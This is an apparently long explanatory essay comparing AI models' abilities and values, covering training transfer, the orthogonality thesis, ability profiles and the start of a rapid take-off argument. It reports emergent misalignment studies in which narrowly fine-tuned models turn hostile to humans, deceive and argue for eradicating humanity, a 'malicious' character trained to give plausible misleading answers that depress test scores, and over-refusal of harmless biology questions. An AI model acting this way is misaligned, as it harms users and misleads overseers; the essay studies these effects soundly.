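This shows that severe forgetting isn't inevitable with supervised fine-tuning. It doesn't fully settle which method is better, because *RL's Razor* also tried dozens of settings for each method and still found an advantage for reinforcement learning. Another remedy is to mix old training material with the new, which greatly reduced forgetting in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026). Joshi and colleagues' tests of old skills included refusing harmful requests, so careless training can also change which requests a model refuses.

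### Specialists from one algorithm

DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in full in 2018, used one algorithm to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. The experiment therefore didn't show whether learning one game would help or harm performance at another.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, took a language model with 4 billion weights and used reinforcement learning to train one copy on mathematics, one on science, one on logic and one on puzzles, with 5,000 problems each. They then tested every copy in all four domains. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

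| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The model improved at mathematics almost as much after training on logic as after training on mathematics, but it improved much more at logic and puzzles when trained on them directly. Yang and colleagues suspect that the original model had already seen a great deal of mathematics, so almost any practice in reasoning helped it use what it had learned. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly found that training in other domains improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, while logic, simulation and questions about tables mostly required training in the same domain.

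Some of these gains may have little to do with knowledge. The science test offers four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, but the untrained model scored only about 10%, probably because it often failed to give an answer the software could read. Training on mathematics raised its science score to just under 20%, still worse than guessing.

The order of training mattered too. A copy trained only on science scored 38.3% on the science test. After further training on mathematics, it scored 25.4%, about what guessing would give. A copy trained on the same two subjects in the reverse order, mathematics and then science, scored 40.8%.

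Mixing the domains avoided much of this damage. A copy trained on mathematics, science and logic together scored slightly lower than the specialist in mathematics (80.4% against 82.8%), but higher than the specialists in science (40.0% against 38.3%) and logic (95.4% against 88.1%). This is some evidence against Goldfeder and colleagues' expectation that a system that does many things will do each worse than a specialist. But mathematics, science and logic have far more in common than protein folding and laundry, and the trade-off may be different in a larger model.

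Studies have found different results on whether training a model on mathematics improves its programming. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on mathematics raised a model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 24.4 points, although the training problems included almost no programming. Training on general conversation raised the score by 23.8 points, so the gain was not specific to mathematics. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made models worse at programming. Its results also depended on whether the starting model had already learned to follow instructions. Training on mathematics may mainly help models with undeveloped programming skills, because they can benefit from any practice in reasoning and have less skill to lose.

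### Faster answers from an unchanged model

The simplest change is to run a trained model on faster chips, which gives answers of the same quality sooner. This matters much more to someone who needs the answer during a phone call than to someone who will read it the next morning.

Greater speed can also lead to better answers when there is a deadline. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model that produces tokens faster can do more reasoning in the same time. Suppose DeepSeek-R1-32B has 40 seconds for each competition problem. At 50 tokens a second it can write 2,000 tokens, and by Zhou and colleagues' figures it would solve about 38% of the problems. At 300 tokens a second it can write 12,000 and would solve about 56%. Beyond that speed, it would finish sooner but solve no more problems.

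## Experiments that change an AI model's values

Further training can change a model's preferences as well as its abilities. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how far a mind's values can vary without affecting its abilities.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, and called this the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to refer to skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. The same skills would help a machine cure malaria or count every grain of sand on a beach, whichever was its final goal.

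He says "almost" because a mind with very little memory couldn't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis could be true even if morality is objective. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a machine might plan very well but lack whatever it takes to grasp moral facts, if there are any.

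The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, but people often mistake it for a claim about which minds are likely. Any engine could go into a car of any colour, but factories don't make every combination equally often. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal. In 2012 he also thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values. The reverse may be true for language models, because they learn from human writing.

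Deutsch thinks values and ability are connected in the long run. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that moral ideas can be objectively better or worse, and that people improve them the same way they improve scientific ones, by guessing and criticising their guesses. He imagines an enslaved American in the nineteenth century writing a bestselling book. The book might ruin the explanation behind the claim that Providence intended black people to be slaves, even though it wouldn't logically refute the claim. On this view, a mind that is good at finding errors can also find its own moral errors.

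Deutsch doesn't think cleverness guarantees goodness. In his interview with Patel, he said an AGI could in principle be good or evil. He can therefore accept Bostrom's claim about what is possible, and the two differ mainly over what happens as a mind learns. Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals, because if they changed, it would stop working for what it wants now. For the same reason, a vegetarian might refuse a pill that would make her love steak. Deutsch's view suggests that a mind free to criticise all its ideas would eventually criticise its goals too. No experiment has tested this on a mind much more capable than a person.

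Keeping goals separate from ability also takes extra computation. A machine could have one part that predicts the results of actions, another that stores its goal and another that searches for a plan. Its owner could then replace the goal without changing the other parts, but the machine would have to search for a plan before every decision. Reinforcement learning often produces a network that has learned which action tends to earn a reward in each situation. This network takes less computation because it acts without searching and needn't learn anything that doesn't affect its reward. If the reward changes, however, much of what it learned may be useless. Similarly, Alice, who memorised the routes to her office and the shops, would have to learn a new route if she changed jobs.

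This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, since a mind that takes a lot of resources to build is still possible. But it is a reason to expect many real systems to have abilities suited to the goals they trained on. Language models may be less affected than a network trained on a single game, because most of what they learn from text is useful for many purposes.

### Narrow training with broad effects

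In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests said that the insecure code was for a class on computer security, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause.

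Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Other teams produced it by training models from several families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that 27% of a model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on the medical or sports advice, and 35% after training on the financial advice. The effect differs from a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help while its answers to open-ended questions get worse.

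A model that starts giving bad answers may have become malicious, or it may just have become worse at answering. To tell these apart, Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured their behaviour and ability before and after training. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including hostility to humans, deception and flattery, and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. The ability tests covered science questions, mathematical word problems and following instructions.

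If a model misbehaves at a rate r before training and r′ after it, the shift is:

Shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that goes from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.5, because it moved halfway from 20% to 100%. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Shift, all eight behaviours | Shift, hostility to humans | Change in ability, points | Change in share of coherent answers, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
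| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.46 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.35 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.24 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.24 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.25 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.07 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B changed in values without losing measured ability: both became much more hostile to humans and did slightly better on the ability tests. Ministral-3-14B changed most, but its ability score also fell by nearly seven points, which may account for some of its bad answers.

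The ability tests probably missed some of the damage. Gemma-3-12B's share of coherent answers fell by 14 percentage points, which makes it less useful whatever it scores on science questions. Domingues and colleagues excluded incoherent answers when they scored behaviour, so nonsense didn't count as malice. But one of the eight behaviours they scored was making up facts, which may reflect a model's knowledge more than its values. Hostility to humans is therefore better evidence about values than the average across all eight behaviours.

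For 12 of the 13 datasets, the team also trained copies on the same prompts with good answers, and those copies hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the content of the bad answers caused the shift. It is less clear why Qwen3.8-27B didn't change. One possible reason is that the small set of weights the team added and trained reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of that model's 64 layers. The team also trained each combination only once, and a different random seed might change the order of the models.

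Two models can also become misaligned in different ways. Betley's original test has only eight questions. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to them on average, but had a shift of 0.18 on discrimination. Models trained on one set of wrong mathematical answers also passed the eight questions, but had a shift of 0.31 on deception.

### Characters a model already knows

Training a model on bad code might make it hostile because it has learned to imitate many characters from its training text, and the narrow training strengthens its tendency to imitate the villains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified a pattern of activity inside a model that represents a "toxic persona". Amplifying the pattern made the model misbehave more, and suppressing it made the model misbehave less. A little further training on good answers, even on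 an unrelated subject, could reverse the misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. Amplifying a single pattern made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found stories about villains and domination.

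Other evidence suggests that the characters exist before the narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant structure from a model that had not yet been misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

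This would explain why a small dataset can change a model's values with little loss of ability, since the model has very little to learn. It also limits what the experiments show about Bostrom's thesis. They show that a model can take on values that are common in human stories. A machine that cared only about counting sand would be much further from those values, and none of these experiments tried to make one.

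### Training a model towards a chosen character

Developers also change values on purpose. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave three small models 11 different characters, such as sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious. For each character, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions in that character, and the researchers trained the small model to favour those answers over its own. They then trained it on 12,000 texts it had written itself, in which it described its character or talked to another copy of itself.

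To measure the change, the team gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A second model read the first model's answer to a user and guessed which trait it had adopted. The team used the guesses from 25,000 such answers to calculate an Elo rating for each of about 150 traits. Before training, the three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44. After all three were trained on the loving character, the average was 0.87, so training can make models more alike as well as more different. But the model that guessed the traits had also written the example answers, which might have made the effect look larger.

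The trained models usually kept their new characters even when users told them to stop any role-play and answer naturally. They did so more reliably than models that had only received written instructions.

Maiya and colleagues tested how capable three of the characters are. The "flourishing" character is candid and puts the good of humanity first. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

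| Model and test | Original, % | Loving, % | Flourishing, % | Malicious, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 67.4 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 73.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.4 | 47.9 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 35.8 |

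The paper concludes that character training has little or no effect on ability, except for the malicious character. This is mostly right, but Qwen lost about seven points on TruthfulQA with both of the kind characters. It also gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Training a model to be loving is unlikely to improve its grammar that much, so some of these changes probably come from how the model handles test formats.

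The malicious Llama's score on MMLU fell by 13.5 points, but it may have learned to give wrong answers rather than lost knowledge. Its character description called for plausible advice that would mislead people, and many of its training examples were subtly wrong. Test scores are a reliable measure of ability only when a model gives the best answers it can, and changing its values can stop it from doing so.

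In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) changed a model's preferences more directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 questions asking which of two outcomes it preferred. The target answers came from a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger Llama model played six Americans with profiles drawn from census data. On new questions, the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They also penalised changes to the model's internal activity on ordinary text, which they say preserved its performance, but they give no ability scores from before and after training. The experiment is good evidence that training can change preferences, but weak evidence that ability stays the same.

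### Where different models agree

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the preferences of 23 models from several developers. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%.

More capable models had more coherent preferences. A model's preferences are incoherent if, for example, it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes produced such a cycle. More capable models also had preferences more similar to each other's, when each model was compared with the four closest to it in MMLU score.

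They suggest that models converge because they learn from much of the same text. Developers also train most chatbots to be helpful and inoffensive, which could have the same effect. Some of the convergence may not be real, because a weak model that answers partly at random will look unlike every other model even if its underlying preferences are the same. The 23 models also don't show what would happen if a developer deliberately trained a very capable model towards unusual values.

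The shared preferences weren't always ones developers would choose. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly.

### Where they differ

Models disagree much more when two good aims conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 difficult requests. In one, a user about to meet the company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a new computer system will halve costs. The model has to choose between doing what the user asked and protecting the business. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

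The models often differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models to efficiency. For example, some Claude models declined a request to write a letter in the voice of the user's dead father, while most of the other models treated the request as harmless. But models from the same developer didn't consistently agree on business effectiveness and social equity.

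Zhang and colleagues didn't match the models by ability, but the five OpenAI models shared some priorities even though they included large and "mini" versions. This suggests that a developer's choices affect those priorities more than ability does. The comparison of priorities used only requests on which the models disagreed a lot, so models probably differ less in everyday use. Some differences also came from outside the models. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless questions about biology because Anthropic ran it with a separate safety filter.

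These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that models' values converge. Capable models seem to agree about which outcomes are good but differ over what to do when getting one means giving up another. Similarly, two doctors may both value health above money and still disagree about how much to tell a frightened patient.

### Preferences and conduct

Two minds can behave similarly without having similar values. In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would often want the same means, such as staying in existence. For example, one assistant might do careful work because it cares about its users, and another because it wants to avoid being replaced.

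A model's preferences may not predict its behavior either. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the one it had ranked highest. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B did so only 37% of the time before its retraining and 30% after. Maiya and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling a model to adopt a personality changed how it described itself more than how it behaved. All of these tests measure what a model writes in a short exchange, but a model that works for hours with access to a company's files and email has many more chances to act on its values or against them.

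## Ability profiles compared across AI models

Experiments on a single model show how minds built by one algorithm could differ, while comparing released models shows how they actually differ. A single score describes these models fairly well if the same ones do best in mathematics, programming and science, but describing them requires an ability profile if each is best at something different.

### How much one number captures

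Principal component analysis can show how much a single overall mark leaves out. Suppose a hundred pupils each take ten exams. The first component is the weighted total of the ten marks that varies most from pupil to pupil. If pupils who do well in one exam usually do well in the others, all ten weights are positive and this total works like an overall mark. The second component is another weighted total, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. It might have positive weights on the sciences and negative ones on languages, which would separate pupils who are relatively better at science from those who are relatively better at languages.

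The share of the variation that the first component captures depends on how strongly the tests correlate and on how many there are. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the share is:

Share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The share of variance explained by the first principal component depends partly on the number of tests. With five uncorrelated tests, the share is 20%, because each test contributes a fifth of the total variance. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the share is 60% with five tests and about 52% with thirty. A high share is therefore less impressive when it comes from only a few tests.

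*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, applies this method to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The first component captured about half the variation in scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so models that did well on science questions also tended to do well on programming and mathematics.

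The second component was much smaller and hardly larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, and negative weights on understanding video and on very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called it "Claudiness". A model with a low score is weaker at agentic tasks than its overall score would suggest, but it may still be good at them.

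The named models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers' priorities may have changed since. Epoch also estimated missing scores from the five most similar models. This can make models look more alike than they are and so strengthen the first component.

Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to improve each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics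 as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, although such data might improve performance on other tasks too.

Epoch AI has also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch concludes that correlations are nearly as high across kinds as within them. A programming benchmark therefore predicts how models rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics benchmark does, though some of the correlations are based on as few as five models. One paragraph of Epoch's explanation swaps the two medians, which must be a slip because it contradicts Epoch's conclusion.

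### Newer models and bigger models

Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet read better, because both feet and reading skills grow with age. Release date can similarly make AI models' scores on different tests correlate. Epoch's data for one benchmark cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

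Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variation in scores. Release date explained 47% of the variation on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and 72% on GPQA Diamond (very difficult science questions). Those links alone would make scores on the two tests correlate at about 0.58. Krakauer then subtracted the effect of release date, so that each score showed only how far a model was above or below the trend. The first component still captured 77% of the variation, so models released at about the same time do seem to differ in overall ability.

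Krakauer also argues that this general factor has weakened as developers have begun to specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. But the last group has only four models, so one unusual model could change the result a great deal. Four models can also differ along at most three dimensions, which means the first component would capture at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. When Krakauer added models one at a time to a single growing sample, the share stayed above 90%. He treats his results as provisional because the samples are small.

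He also treats it as a sign of specialisation that most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively once the first component is removed. The average correlation is −0.24, but this is mostly a result of the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero, and a model with positive remainders on some benchmarks must have negative ones on others. If the five remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation is about −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pairs that still correlate positively are more informative. GPQA Diamond and a set of competition mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval had one of 0.53. Models that are good at hard reasoning for their overall level are therefore not always the ones that are good at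 routine calculation and code.

Model size is another possible common cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 19 tests from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logical deduction to recommending films. The average correlation between the tests was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when he controlled for the number of weights in each model. In a conventional analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. When Kearns included model size and transformed the scores to allow for floors and ceilings, he instead found two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%.

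He thinks the dominant factor largely reflected model size. But transforming the scores without including size gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the factor was probably broken up by the transformation rather than by controlling for size. Also, if making a model bigger improves a single deep ability, controlling for size removes much of the variation in that ability.

### GPT-5's uneven profile

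Benchmarks mostly test what developers want their models to do, so they can miss weaknesses in abilities that people take for granted. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues instead based their tests on a theory of human abilities. The tests cover ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means matching a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
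| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, but the two models scored the same on speed and on storing and retrieving long-term memories. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Epoch's deep world, in which all abilities would improve together. But some of the gains probably came from letting the model handle sound and pictures, rather than from making it better at thinking.

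Scores also varied within individual abilities. In working memory, GPT-5 got full marks for holding text and none for holding sounds. When drawing on what it knew, it did fairly well at producing ideas but got no points for avoiding made-up facts.

No 2026 model seems to have published scores on the same scheme. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) uses figures from the 2025 table.

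The categories used for human abilities may not be the best ones for AI models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, think working memory and processing speed aren't very informative about AI systems. They rated what more than 16,000 test questions demand on 18 scales, which include logical reasoning, understanding other minds and several branches of knowledge. A question might need level 4 on understanding other minds and no mathematics. A model's level on each scale is based on how its success rate falls as questions demand more on that scale, so adding other models to the comparison doesn't change its profile.

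Across 15 language models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer were better at reasoning and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. Two developers could therefore start with the same learning algorithm and produce different ability profiles, one by building a bigger model and the other by training a smaller one to reason at length.

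*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a profile that shows what percentage of a sample of people a system outperforms on each of ten abilities. According to the proposal, a system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample. This standard is more demanding than it sounds, because few people are above the median on all ten. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one person in eleven would meet it.

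### Whether strengths make up for weaknesses

GPT-5's total of 57% is an ordinary average of ten scores, so ten extra points for mathematics would raise it as much as ten for memory. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Because GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, its geometric mean is 0%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, places both averages in one family. For n scores s₁ to sₙ:

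M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p gets close to 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati also imagines a model with the same profile as GPT-5 except for a score of 30% on storing memories.

| Type of average | GPT-5, % | GPT-5 with 30% for storing memories, % |
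|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0 | 54 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0 | 49 |

Improving the weakest ability adds only three points to the ordinary average but 54 to the geometric mean.

The right average depends on the work. Suppose an office gets some requests to translate letters and others to add up invoices. A model that is excellent at translation but hopeless at arithmetic can still handle many of them, so an ordinary average describes its usefulness fairly well. But if every job involves translating an invoice and then checking the total, the model fails all of them. Similarly, a model that can't store new memories may write an excellent proof in one session but would struggle in a job where each week's work depends on the last.

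Fourati would rather not choose one value of p, so he averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. But the formula breaks down when a score is zero and p is negative, so he replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. For this reason he gives GPT-5's geometric mean as 16% and not 0%. (He also uses an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.)

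That tiny number has a large effect. With the scores in the table above, Fourati's method gives GPT-5 about 23%. Replacing the zero with 1% of full marks rather than a millionth raises the result to about 36%, although no test could reliably distinguish the two. Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because GPT-5 scored only 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, since half marks on one test need not mean the same as half marks on another.

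*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that people still have to choose the weights and the method of averaging, even though the list of abilities comes from established psychology. Equal gains in points may also differ in difficulty. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* distinguishes gaps that ordinary engineering could close from those that need a breakthrough like the first reasoning models, or an even bigger change. Publishing the whole profile is usually safer, because anyone with a particular job in mind can then see whether a weakness matters.

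### Models and people on the same scales

Epoch combines benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D, 88% when it is two units above and 27% when it is one unit below. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI compares the resulting capability score to an IQ score and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field.

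A single number of this kind works less well when people take the same tests as the models. Most people solve abstract puzzles easily but do little better than guessing on advanced science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking of people and models can fit both results.

An extended version of the index, with data up to August 2026, therefore gives each test-taker four scores, one each for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. Its test-takers include nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. The extended version was much better than a single scale at predicting scores that the analysts had held back.

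The best models outscored every human group on tests of scientific knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the best model scored 94.6% and experts in the relevant field scored 81.2%. These tests reward wide recall, so the result doesn't show that models are better at doing scientific research. On abstract puzzles, the best models had probably overtaken average people but still trailed experts. On agentic tasks, they were roughly level with skilled non-specialists.

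The data behind these comparisons are thin. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and a typical test-taker has about six scores. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of four scales until the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that each new model in a series is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below average people on abstract puzzles. People also rank above the models on the scale defined by older question-and-answer tests, but nobody has run those tests on the latest models.

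Models newer than these data, such as GPT-6 Astra, may already have changed the comparison on puzzles. The gap between Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores with two different harnesses (the software around the model) suggests that how far models trail people depends partly on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 isn't one of the tests that define the puzzle scale, so these scores don't show where Astra would fall on that scale.

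The choice of tests also affects the single index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that adding many hard programming benchmarks favours models that are good at programming, making them seem to have improved in general. It adds that a common scale works for people because human brains are alike, and for language models because they are alike too. Both scales would work less well if people took AI benchmarks and models took IQ tests. Ratings might also depend on the rater's own abilities, since a scientist who was a bat might rate human vision as astonishing and human sonar as terrible.

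### Reliability

Two models can complete equally hard tasks half the time and still differ in how reliably they complete easier ones. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures this with time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. Its 80% horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time.

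On METR's original set of tasks, mostly software, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success depends on the logarithm of a task's length. The curve through those two points gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 43% chance on an eight-hour one.

Suppose another model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. It is more reliable than Opus 4.5 on one-hour tasks, but by the same formula it would complete only 6% of eight-hour tasks. The better choice depends on how much harm a failure would do. A programmer who can test the code and try again may prefer Opus 4.5, while a company that pays invoices automatically may want the model that rarely fails on short tasks.

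The 50% and 80% horizons don't always grow at the same rate. According to the figures in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 40%. Both estimates are uncertain, because METR had few tasks that long. The length of a task also depends on who does it. On tasks from maintaining METR's code, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired for comparison.

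Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. In 2025 METR used existing benchmarks to estimate them for other fields. The best models had horizons of about an hour or more on many reasoning and programming tests, but only about two minutes on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. METR thought that poor tools for controlling the screen might explain part of this gap. The gap may be different for newer models, but a time horizon for software can't describe a model's whole ability profile.

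### What correlations leave open

Psychologists distinguish a general factor that summarises test scores from a general ability that causes them. Krakauer applies the same distinction to AI. The correlations between test scores across models are good evidence only for the general factor.

Suppose models had ten separate abilities, and a developer with twice the budget spent twice as much on each. Models from richer developers would do better at everything, so every correlation between abilities would be positive and the first component would be large, even though improving one ability never helped another. Controlling for release date and model size wouldn't rule out this explanation, because developers also differ in the quality of their data, researchers and training methods.

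A weak general factor among the best models wouldn't show that they lack a common ability, because they might all have it to the same degree, much as nearly all people can learn a language.

Experiments distinguish the two explanations better, because researchers change one thing and measure what happens elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that training a model on logic helped it with mathematics but hardly with puzzles, a result somewhere between Epoch's two scenarios.

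Epoch AI suggests another test, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether generally more capable models score higher on it. Outsiders can't tell which tasks are unusual, though, because they don't know what the models saw in training. Epoch thinks that even in the contingent world, developers could keep improving models at everything, but would have to pay for each improvement separately.

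## Arguments about rapid take-off

People who expect a rapid take-off, lasting days to months, usually start from differences between machines and people, such as that machines can run faster and can be copied. Sceptics mostly accept these differences but doubt they would speed up everything a take-off requires.

### Speed and copying

The simplest argument relies on speed and the number of copies:

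1. Someone builds a machine that can do whatever a human AI researcher does.
2. Better chips can run it a thousand times faster, and its owner can run many copies.
3. AI research is limited mainly by how much thinking researchers can do.
4. AI research will therefore go enormously faster, and superintelligence will soon follow.

A machine thinking at a thousand times human speed would do a year of human thinking in under nine hours. If the work can be split among them, a thousand copies could do a thousand years' worth in the same time.

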